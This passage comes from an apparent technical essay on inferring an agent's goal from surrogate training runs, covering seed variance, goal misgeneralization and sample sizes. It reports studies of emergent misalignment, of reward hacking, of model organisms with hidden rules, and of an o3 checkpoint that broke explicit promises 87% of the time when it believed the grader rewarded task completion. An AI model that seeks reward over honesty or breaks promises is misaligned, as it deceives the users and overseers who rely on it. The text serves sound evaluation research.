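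Some of the variation may come from how far each run has learned its task. Qwen3-235B still showed no significant misalignment at step 24 of 40 with one seed, but with the other this was true only up to step 12. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked at this more directly. They trained one model on risky financial advice, varied how the learning rate changed over training, and searched for runs that stayed better aligned than others despite fitting the training data at least as well.

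Zhang and colleagues found that how well a run fit the training data largely predicted how misaligned it was, with no strong exceptions. On a set of 24 questions, there seemed to be some exceptions, and one run scored 16 to 17 points higher out of 100 than another that had fit the training data less well. With 200 or more questions, the largest such difference shrank to between about 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the apparent difference had come from using too few questions.

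This is evidence that differences between runs can be small, but it covers one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule rather than the seed. They also compared averages over many questions. Two runs with the same average could still answer individual questions very differently, which matters when a tester plans to place the target agent in a single situation.

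### The shape of the spread

The standard deviation between runs doesn't show how the agents are distributed. In the choice between red and green lines, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found agents across the whole range from one preference to the other. In other tests, agents may form two groups with few in between, or nearly all may behave alike, with a rare outlier like Agent-439.

Averaging over runs can hide these patterns. Suppose half the agents trained on a reward reach the gem first in 80% of mazes and the other half do so in 20%. The average is 50%, the same as if every agent were indifferent, although none of them is. A rare outlier barely changes the average or the standard deviation, so both would look reassuring even if the target agent were the outlier.

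The spread also depends on the test, as much as on the reward or the training procedure. The same maze agents mostly agreed when tested with a red line and a yellow gem, but split when the line was green. The taxi networks went from perfect agreement to complete disagreement when the task grew from five jobs to seven. Little spread on one test therefore doesn't guarantee little on another, so a tester has to measure it on the test that the target agent will face.

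## Deciding whether a surrogate stands for a goal or for a training history

Suppose a tester trains ten surrogates to reach lines, but in the test maze one of them heads quickly for the yellow gem almost every time. Whether it still counts as a line surrogate depends on what the tester wants to know about the target agent.

### Trained on a reward, or pursuing it

The *training hypothesis* for a reward R is that the target agent was trained on R. The *pursuit hypothesis* is that it pursues R, whatever reward it was trained on. If an agent trained on the line reward learned to chase gems because they are yellow, the training hypothesis is true for the line reward and the pursuit hypothesis is true for a reward for yellow things.

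Under the training hypothesis, the gem-chasing surrogate is an example of what line training produces. If one in ten line-trained agents behaves this way, the prediction for a line-trained target should include a 10% chance of it. Every surrogate stays, even one that wanders aimlessly, because the prediction should reflect the variation between training runs. Under the pursuit hypothesis, the same surrogate is mislabeled because it competently pursues something other than lines. Counting it as a line-seeker would make the prediction less precise for agents that do seek lines.

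Both readings appear in the literature. Langosco and colleagues predict paths from agents trained on the reward, but they also allow a formula for the probability of a path $\tau$, $p(\tau \mid R) \propto \exp(R(\tau))$, which makes paths that collect more reward more likely however the agent came about. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy by its likely origin, that is, by how much more probable the policy is if someone drew a reward at random and optimized it than if someone drew a policy at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure only how well a goal predicts what the policy does.

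Developers know which reward they used, so they usually care about the pursuit hypothesis. The training hypothesis matters more to an outsider, such as an auditor who suspects that a developer rewarded something it didn't disclose. The two are related by

$$P(y \mid x, \text{trained on } R) = \sum_G P(\text{pursues } G \mid \text{trained on } R)\; P(y \mid x, \text{pursues } G),$$

provided that the training reward makes no further difference to behavior once the agent's goal is given, which is only roughly true. Sorting surrogates by the goal they pursue therefore doesn't make run spread disappear. Much of it moves into the first factor, the chance that training on R produces an agent with goal G.

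### When two rewards never differ in training

If two reward functions give the same value at every step that could occur in the surrogates' training, no test can show which one the target agent was trained on. The proof compares two training runs side by side.

Write $\omega$ for everything that chance decides in a run: the starting weights, the sequence of mazes and the random draws behind each action. Take two runs with the same $\omega$, one on reward $R_1$ and the other on $R_2$. They start with the same weights. If they still have the same weights after $k$ updates, they take the same actions in the same mazes and collect the same rewards, so they compute the same next update. By induction they finish with the same policy:

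$$\pi(R_1, \omega) = \pi(R_2, \omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega .$$

The tester draws $\omega$ from the same distribution for both rewards, so the two populations of surrogates have the same distribution of policies. For any test $x$ and outcome $y$, then, $P(y \mid x, R_1) = P(y \mid x, R_2) = P(y \mid x)$. Both terms in the formula for goal information equal $H(y \mid x)$, so the goal information is zero. This also holds when $y$ is the results of a whole series of tests, so repeating tests doesn't help. Looking inside the networks doesn't help either, because their weights also have the same distribution.

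This is the situation for "line" and "yellow" in the original mazes, but a tester with few surrogates could easily miss it. If half of all runs produce agents that favor the gem, five "line" surrogates and five "yellow" surrogates will contain different numbers of gem-seekers about 75% of the time by chance.

The result concerns labels that come from the training reward. A maze with a red line and a yellow gem can still separate agents that pursue lines from agents that pursue yellow things, if training produces both kinds.

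The proof requires the two reward functions to give identical rewards, which is stricter than requiring them to have the same optimal policies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level of a game *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In one of the paper's games, a mouse collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. With 3 keys and 10 chests, a mouse that wants keys and one that wants opened chests should do nearly the same things. But the two rewards come at different moments, so training on them could still produce different populations of agents.

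Conversely, a small difference between two rewards may have almost no effect on behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the true goal while varying the share of levels in which the proxy called for different behavior. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents kept following the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in a third. Below those thresholds, a surrogate trained to find cheese goes to the corner where the cheese usually is, much like one trained to reach the corner.

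Sometimes new training situations don't separate the goals. Language models often train against a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs, and a model may learn to do what the grader rewards or what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that models with these two goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Adding more kinds of tasks doesn't change this as long as the grader scores them correctly.

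Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke an explicit promise in 87% of attempts when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

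They checked the method on three versions of an open model, each trained to please a different party (the grader, users or the company's leadership). These versions were in effect surrogates with known goals. In short programming tasks, each sided with the party it had learned to please. A simpler design, which changed one party's preference at a time, had failed this check. When the version trained to please leadership read that EU law required a coding style, it would conclude that leadership must support EU law and adopt the style. Its behavior changed about equally whichever party the documents described, so the test couldn't reveal its goal.

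### Resemblance and goal content

Surrogates trained only in the target agent's own mazes resemble the target but may not have the goals they are labelled with. Widening their training so that the rewards differ makes them more likely to have those goals but less like the target, so they may see, move and make mistakes differently.

Narrow training can even leave a goal with no surrogates. A tester who sorted Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents by whether they chose a red line or a yellow gem would have many yellow-seekers but hardly any line-seekers to compare them with.

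Losing resemblance also has drawbacks. In goal recognition, a field that infers an actor's goal from part of its path, programs usually compare the path with the best possible policy for each goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) instead learns one policy per goal from recordings of imperfect actors. This raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5 when the actors had a systematic bias and by about 0.1 to 0.3 when they were merely suboptimal. A predictor that pursues the right goal in the wrong style can therefore badly misidentify the actor's goal. This method needs recordings from actors whose goals are already known, which a tester with a single target agent doesn't have.

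For language models, the evidence comes from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to show a particular behavior so that they can practice detecting it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 organisms that another group had trained to follow a hidden rule about, for example, when to buy a car. The organisms kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for how natural the written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues also trained their own organisms with ordinary chat data mixed in, which others had recommended as a way to make organisms more realistic. In all six comparisons, this made the written reasoning less natural, because the organisms picked up features of the chat data, such as bulleted lists.

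These side effects may change what a test finds, though not in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues trained organisms to make biased medical decisions, then read words off the organisms' internal activations. When the bias concerned a patient's race, the words revealed more about it in organisms that had kept more medical accuracy, but when it concerned gender, they revealed less in organisms that had kept more chat quality. These are correlations, and they concern installed behaviors rather than goals.

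The trade-off is not strict. When Wang and colleagues moved one organism's weights a fifth of the way back toward the original model, its biased behavior stayed about as frequent. The behavior became too rare only when they moved the weights two fifths of the way.

A tester can also use both kinds of surrogate, narrow ones to estimate how often training like the target's leads to each goal, and wide ones to see how an agent with each goal behaves in the test. These are the two factors in the equation above. No published study seems to have tried combining them this way.

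### Scoring each surrogate

Under the pursuit hypothesis, each surrogate needs three scores on each test: how well it does by its own reward, how well it does by each rival reward, and whether it is competent at all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check on their agents as a group. The agents earned high returns on ordinary levels, which showed that they were competent. On levels that separate the proxy goal from the true goal, they earned high returns by the proxy and low returns by the true goal.

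A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. With 50,000 test levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. A better baseline has the surrogate's own skills and lacks only the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek provided such a baseline by using an invisible object to measure accidental contact.

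MacDermott and colleagues offer a graded score that works at any level of skill. It measures how much better than chance a goal predicts an agent's actions, using the skill level that fits them best. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.28 bits if it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, and 1 bit if it always does. A mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it, so the tester also has to check whether the agent is seeking the goal or avoiding it. Easy goals score low even for perfect agents, because many policies would reach them anyway, so doing well on an easy test is weak evidence that a surrogate pursues its goal.

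Competence includes being able to detect the object. If an agent relies on the green channel and so can't see red lines, choosing the gem doesn't show that it prefers yellow. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. An easier check is to place only a red line in the maze and time how long the agent takes to reach it. The target agent needs the same check.

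With these scores, the tester can sort the surrogates:

- Keep a competent surrogate that does well by its own reward.
- Relabel a competent surrogate that does badly by its own reward and well by a rival on the list.
- Down-weight a competent surrogate that falls in between, by dividing it among the goals it partly fits.
- Drop a surrogate that isn't competent in the test, and record how often this happens.

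### Ten surrogates in one maze

Suppose the tester adds some red lines and yellow gems to the training mazes, so that the two rewards differ, and trains five surrogates on each reward. The tester then tests all ten with the red line and the yellow gem. The numbers are invented. As before, 80% represents a full preference and 96 steps represents aimless movement.

| Surrogates | Training reward | Gem first | Average steps | Decision |
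|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Line | 20% | 4 | Keep as line |
| D | Line | 80% | 4 | Relabel as yellow |
| E | Line | 50% | 4 | Half to line, half to yellow |
| F, G, H | Yellow | 80% | 4 | Keep as yellow |
| I | Yellow | 20% | 4 | Relabel as line |
| J | Yellow | 50% | 96 | Drop |

D has also passed the check with a red line alone, so it can see the line and still prefers the gem.

To test the training hypothesis, the tester ignores the last column and averages over all five surrogates in each group. Line-trained surrogates reach the gem first in 38% of mazes and yellow-trained ones in 62%. Suppose the two rewards are equally likely beforehand. If the target agent then reaches the gem first in a single run, the probability that it was trained on the yellow reward rises to 62%. The test gives 0.04 bits of information about the training reward.

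For the pursuit hypothesis, the line group is A, B, C, I and half of E, and it reaches the gem first in 23% of mazes on average. The yellow group is D, F, G, H and the other half of E, and its average is 77%. The same outcome now raises the probability that the target pursues yellow things to 77%, and the test provides 0.22 bits of information.

The two numbers are answers to different questions, so the larger one isn't better. It also assumes even starting odds, which a developer who knows the training reward shouldn't use. Three and a half of the five line-trained surrogates count as line-seekers, so a developer who trained the target on the line reward in these same mazes should start at 70% for lines and 30% for yellow. One gem-first run then raises yellow to 58%. If the target trained only in the original mazes, the starting odds should come from surrogates trained there too.

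### Whether dropping surrogates is circular

Testers train surrogates to find out what an agent with each goal does in the test. A tester who removes every line surrogate that goes for the gem will find that line surrogates go for the line. This result isn't evidence of how agents with that goal behave, because the tester assumed it when choosing which surrogates to remove.

For the ten surrogates above, this objection is mostly right. The 20% and 80% are just the rates of accidental contact, and one agent with an invisible object in its maze would have been enough to measure them.

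This argument is weaker when success is easier to recognize than to predict. A reward function can score a path that nobody could have predicted. The robot policies that dropped a peg and grasped it again scored well using a technique that their reward didn't specify. A tester could have removed the policies that failed at the task without assuming anything about that technique. The tester would still assume that an agent with a goal does well by that goal when it can, but this is close to what having a goal means here.

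The tester can also allow for surrogates that have no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to judge whether a path is better explained by an "agent" heading for one of several targets, with some mistakes, or by a "device" that reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. In the paper's grid world, a path straight to a balloon favored the agent explanation by about 900 to 1. A path that took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away favored it even more, because a simple reaction rule would be unlikely to get there. A path that turned at every wall was classified as a device, though an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. Under this comparison, the tester attributes a goal to a surrogate only if the agent explanation is more probable, which it can be even when the surrogate makes mistakes. The result still depends on the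 observer's list of goals and starting probabilities.

As a further safeguard, a tester can label the surrogates in one set of situations and use the labels to predict behavior in another. This isn't circular, because the prediction can turn out wrong. But the labels may not carry over. A tester who labeled Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents by their behavior when the line was green would call many of them line-seekers, but those agents would go for the gem when the line was red.

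Ties between equally short routes are a harder problem for the reply. If we classify an agent only by which object it reached first, we mislabel a line-seeker as a gem-seeker when its route happened to cross the gem. Scoring the return avoids that mistake, but we can't predict from the reward which of the tied routes a line-seeker will take. That depends on the training run, so the prediction has to include this part of the spread between runs even under the pursuit hypothesis.

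The reply also assumes that the target agent, if it has a goal, pursues it competently in the test. Arghal and colleagues show how strong the assumptions are under which experiments on behavior can identify a goal: perfect generalization to new environments, optimal behavior, full observability and freedom to design the environments. Surrogates that lose their competence in the test are evidence that generalization is not perfect there. If half of them do, the target may well do the same, and a prediction based only on the other half will be too confident. The tester should then keep a separate prediction for a target that loses its competence.

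Finally, the target's goal may be missing from the list of candidates. Agent-439 chose white gems over yellow lines, so it would count as a white-seeker if "white" were a candidate, but as a gem-seeker if the list had only "lines" and "gems". Surrogate E has a similar problem, since an agent whose goal is to reach any object would also split evenly between the line and the gem.

Adding goals until every surrogate fits one doesn't solve this. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation perfectly fits some goal about its own actions. They avoid this by defining goals over outcomes rather than the agent's actions, but a narrow goal can still fit too well. When they enlarged the target area in a grid world, the best policies headed for its nearest squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone. A tester who relabeled such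 a surrogate would replace a correct label with a wrong one. It is safer to list the candidate goals before seeing the surrogates' behavior, relabel only the surrogates that score badly on the reward they were trained on, and allow some probability that none of the listed goals is right.

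## Which training runs to include, and how many

A group of surrogates can show only the effects of what the tester varied between them. If ten surrogates start from the same pretrained network and differ only in the seed of their last training stage, they may behave the same way because the reward favors that behavior or because they all inherited it from the network.

The tester should hold fixed what they know about the target agent's training and vary what they don't. A developer who still has the pretrained network the target came from can start every surrogate from it. An outside auditor who doesn't have it needs surrogates from several pretraining runs, which cost far more.

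### Variation from earlier training stages

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) measures how much the seed matters at each stage of training. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, varying only the starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrower task) to give the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning question used four cities that were all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

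The models' final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 3 models reached 0.40, and 216 scored 0.205 or less, which is about the most a model can score without learning how the two groups of cities relate. Choosing the 27 models with the lowest loss wouldn't have helped much, since only 2 of them were among the 15 best at the mixed questions, about what chance would give.

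Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models, picked to cover the range from best to worst, with 14 seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy, but picking the models this way inflates the figure. When they drew 43 pretraining seeds at random and used ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the share was 73.6%, which is a better estimate of what a tester would face.

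In that random sample, the standard deviation was 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds. A tester who varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore see about half of the full standard deviation of 0.042. Estimates of the average suffer more. If pretraining accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance, then $m$ surrogates from one pretrained model tell the tester as much about the average over all runs as

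$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

fully independent surrogates. With $\rho = 0.736$, ten surrogates are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.4.

These numbers measure an ability, not a goal, and come from an artificial task. Yang and Park also tested two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, by fine-tuning ten public pretraining runs of each on facts about invented people and places. Accuracy on questions that required combining two facts ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. They used a single fine-tuning seed for this comparison, so some of the range may come from fine-tuning.

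In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured something closer to a disposition, namely 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two datasets, with three seeds for each combination. The patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data, and varied only moderately between seeds. This is evidence that surrogates with a shared starting point resemble each other. It doesn't show how much two pretraining runs of the same recipe would differ, because the two pretrained models differ in architecture and pretraining data as well as seed.

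### When language models from different seeds agree

The evidence is mixed on whether large models end up much the same whatever their pretraining seed, and it comes from models much smaller than today's best. If they do, a tester could safely use just one seed.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had similar average accuracy, except for two runs at the largest size, whose training loss had spiked. But their answers to individual questions agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree, was about 0.5. Similar average scores therefore hid many different answers.

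*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the same family of models to track how much next-word predictions differed between seeds during training. The models became more alike early on, while they were learning how common each word is, then moved apart sharply as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Their predictions of the text improved almost throughout training, even while the models were moving apart.

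The models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they differed more at the end of training than at the start. The unusual situations that make good tests are probably more like the rare words.

Somewhat larger models can still vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with eight different seeds, differed greatly in accuracy on several benchmarks. Substantial differences remained when the data order was the same and only the starting weights changed.

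Training runs with different seeds may differ most when a model is only just able to learn something. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters. Models in one cluster scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, and those in the other scored 25% or more. When the share was above 20%, all 80 seeds learned the format. Models with 1.5 billion parameters learned it consistently when the share was 10%.

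Training surrogates smaller than the target saves money, but the surrogates may behave differently from one another when agents of the target's size would not. If the surrogates are even smaller, they might all agree, but only because none of them can learn the skill. Randomizing the last layers also saves money, but the runs then share all their other starting weights, so they probably vary less than separate pretraining runs would.

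### Pairing agents from different runs

In cooperative games, *cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs and measures how well they work together. This exposes differences that training scores hide. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they get 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two players who train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Players from different pairs usually settle on different levers, so they match only about one time in nine.

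To score two trained pairs, A and B, the tester has A's first player play with B's second player, and B's first player play with A's second. The cross-play score is the average of the two expected returns.

Hu and colleagues also trained 12 agents to play Hanabi, a card game with a top score of 25 in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. The agents used four network architectures, with three seeds each. They averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with but only 2.52 with partners from other runs. One agent gave a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Both conventions had earned almost the same reward in training.

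Cross-play reveals such differences because an unfamiliar partner creates situations the agent never met in training. It detects only differences that affect cooperation, and it doesn't apply directly to an agent alone in a maze. But research on cross-play has addressed whether changing the seed is enough, which matters for every tester. Two teams that follow the same description of a training method will also write different code.

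In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) made 22 implementations of one training method, other-play, varying details such as network type, number of layers and learning-rate schedule. They trained eight seeds of each on the cooperative game Yokai, then dropped 11 implementations that scored too low even with their own partners. In the other 11, agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. Changing the implementation therefore revealed no detectable miscoordination beyond what changing the seed had already shown.

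This is encouraging, but other-play is a favorable case, because Hu and colleagues designed it to prevent arbitrary conventions. It trains each agent with partners for whom the game's interchangeable parts, such as equal levers or card colors, have been shuffled. In the lever game, agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that shuffling can't swap with another. Wolski and colleagues could also have missed a gap of a few tenths of a point, because their confidence interval for partners from the same implementation runs from 4.61 to 5.17. Half of the implementations failed to produce competent agents, so implementation details did affect ability.

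Architecture mattered more in Hanabi. With the simplest network, other-play agents from different runs cooperated almost perfectly, but cross-play scores dropped as the network became more complicated. A tester who doesn't know the target's architecture should therefore include runs with different architectures as well as different seeds. Varying small coding details seems less important, at least among implementations that produce competent agents.

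### Sampling runs or searching for policies

Training surrogates with randomly chosen seeds estimates how often each behavior occurs, but it can easily miss rare ones. The alternative is to search deliberately for policies that earn nearly the full reward in different ways. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, present an algorithm that trains $n$ policies together to solve

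$$\max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n} \text{Diversity}(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi_i} \ge \alpha V^* \ \text{ for every } i .$$

The algorithm summarizes each policy by the average of features along its path, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. It rewards each policy for moving its average away from the nearest other policy's average, as long as its return stays above $\alpha$ times the best return. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the algorithm found ten ways for a simulated two-legged body to stand, including on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping.

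These ten policies show part of the range of behavior that the reward allows, but not how common each behavior is. The algorithm produces as many policies as its user asks for and makes them behave differently from one another. A way of standing that 99 in 100 ordinary runs would learn may appear only once, and so may one that no ordinary run would learn. Even if half the policies it found for the line reward chased gems, the proportion of all line-trained agents that do so could be different.

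The search can also miss the differences that matter most here. It compares policies by what they do in the training environment, so it cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in situations that never come up there. To find line-trained agents that behave differently around a red line and a yellow gem, a tester would have to measure return in the training mazes and diversity in the test maze. The tester could then use the search to identify behaviors to look for, and count how many ordinary runs produce each one.

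### How many runs it takes to see a behavior

If a fraction $p$ of training runs produces some behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

For a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, a tester needs 29 runs if it occurs in 1 run in 10, 299 if it occurs in 1 in 100, and 1,497 if it occurs in 1 in 500. The last rate is close to that of the odd maze agent, which turned up once in 512 runs. On one graphics processor, 1,497 runs would take about 1,000 hours in the simplified mazes, at 40 minutes per agent, and nearly seven years in the original mazes, at 40 hours per agent.

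The same formula gives the highest plausible frequency for a behavior that never appears. Setting $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives $p = 0.26$, so a behavior absent from ten runs could still occur in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. Yang and Park apply this to 30 runs from models whose pretraining data never related the two groups of cities. None of the 30 scored above 0.205 on the mixed questions, so probably fewer than 10% of such runs would.

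Recent experiments on large models use far fewer runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition on a model with 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, can make the model misaligned more broadly. The paper tested whether first training the model on invented documents that present reward hacking as acceptable would prevent that broader misalignment. It didn't, as the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

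There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into a group of four and a group of five, and the actual division separates the scores more than any other. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible for groups of these sizes. Four or five runs per condition can be enough to show a large difference in averages. But they give little information about how often a behavior occurs, since a behavior that appears in none of five runs could still occur in 45% of all runs trained the same way.

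Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40. The number also depends on what the tester measures. Across the same three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but it failed to give its answer in the requested form between 3% and 41% of the time, depending on the seed.

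A tester who sorts surrogates by the goal they pursue needs enough surrogates for each goal. If only one run in ten produces a line-seeker, getting ten line-seekers takes 100 runs on average.

### How small groups make a test look informative

Using too few surrogates also makes tests look better than they are. Suppose that in a certain maze, half of all agents trained on the line reward go for the gem, as do half of those trained on the yellow reward, and that each agent always makes the same choice there. An agent's choice is then no evidence of which goal it has. But with only one surrogate per reward, there is a 50% chance that the two surrogates choose differently, which would make the maze appear to separate the two goals perfectly.

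With one surrogate per goal, the two surrogates make the same choice half the time, and the maze correctly appears to carry no information about the goal. The other half of the time they choose differently, and the maze appears to identify the goal perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. On average, the maze appears to carry half a bit when it actually carries none.

With $n$ surrogates per goal, the tester estimates each goal's gem frequency from $n$ agents and puts the two estimates into the formula for goal information. The estimates usually differ a little by chance, and any difference counts as information. The formula never gives a negative number, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. The table shows the average result for this maze and the highest plausible frequency of a behavior that none of the $n$ surrogates shows.

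| Surrogates per goal | Apparent goal information of a worthless test | Highest plausible frequency of an unseen behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 95% |
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 78% |
| 5 | 0.09 bits | 45% |
| 10 | 0.04 bits | 26% |
| 100 | 0.004 bits | 3% |

For larger groups, with $G$ goals, $Y$ possible outcomes and $N$ surrogates in total, the average error is roughly

$$\frac{(G-1)(Y-1)}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

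To keep the error equally small, a test with four possible outcomes therefore needs about three times as many surrogates as a test with two.

An average error of 0.04 bits matters when testers choose the best of many tests, because a worthless test can look useful by chance. With ten surrogates per goal, a worthless test has about a 1.3% chance of appearing to carry at least 0.28 bits, as much as the useful maze with the red line and the yellow gem. Among 100 worthless tests with unrelated results, there is about a 72% chance that at least one looks this good. With one surrogate per goal, even ten such tests would almost certainly include one that seems to identify the goal perfectly.

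Shuffling the goal labels among the surrogates shows how much goal information a test can appear to give by chance. After each shuffle, the tester can recalculate the score of every candidate test and record the highest. If the best score with the real labels is no higher than the recorded scores usually are, the surrogates give no good reason to prefer that test. If a test passes, the tester should estimate its goal information again with newly trained surrogates, because its score on the first group is probably too high.

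## Narrowing the spread before predicting

Training 100 surrogates per goal takes a lot of compute, so a tester may prefer to train a few that behave alike. One way is to train them in situations where the candidate goals require different behavior. Another is to pull separate training runs toward a common policy. A tester can also model how the sequence of training stages shapes an agent's preferences, which explains some of the differences between surrogates. Each of these methods can make predictions more precise without making them more accurate, because the target agent still comes from ordinary training.

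### Training where the candidate goals differ

Line surrogates may vary in how they behave around yellow gems because their training doesn't constrain this behavior. Adding mazes with red lines and yellow gems to the training constrains it, but it is unclear how many such mazes the surrogates need.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, where their agent had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. They trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of its training levels. They measured how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made this failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. With their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

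The 2% figure doesn't apply to every game. In a maze where the cheese originally lay in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues let its position vary within a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as its guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later found thresholds ranging from about 1% to about 10% of levels.

Ordinary training needs this many because failing in rare levels barely lowers an agent's average return. But the agent's *regret* in such a level, the best possible return there minus its own expected return, can be large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore train agents mostly on the levels where the agents' regret is highest, so the rare levels come up more often. They prove that if an agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, its regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels,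 however rare those levels were in training.

In the game with cheese in a corner, ordinary training succeeded only when at least about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest method, which edits levels during training and uses the exact best return for each, succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Regret-based training took about 80 minutes per agent in the two simpler games, compared with 40 for ordinary training.

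The method depends on knowing the best possible return. A version that estimated this from the agent's past scores did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because agents there rarely reach a high score by chance in the levels that matter. The method also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels. Developers may not have one, but a tester training surrogates does, because each candidate goal is a reward function the tester wrote. The main drawback is that the surrogates resemble the target less, because they gain experience it never had.

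In a small environment, a tester can skip training and compute the best policy for each goal in the test itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do a similar calculation to find exact best returns. For the cheese, an algorithm finds the length $d$ of the shortest path, and the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the yellow-line test, the same algorithm would find the shortest routes to the red line and to the gem.

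This soon becomes impractical as keys and chests are added. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the program has to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting them. By the same formula, 10 keys and 10 chests would give about $2 \times 10^{17}$. The computed policy varies between runs only when routes are equally good, but it leaves out the target's habits and mistakes, so it may predict a flawed agent badly.

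### Pulling training runs toward a common policy

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called QED that makes separate training runs end with similar policies. It applies to algorithms that estimate an *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterward. In the theory behind QED, the policy chooses actions with probabilities

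$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

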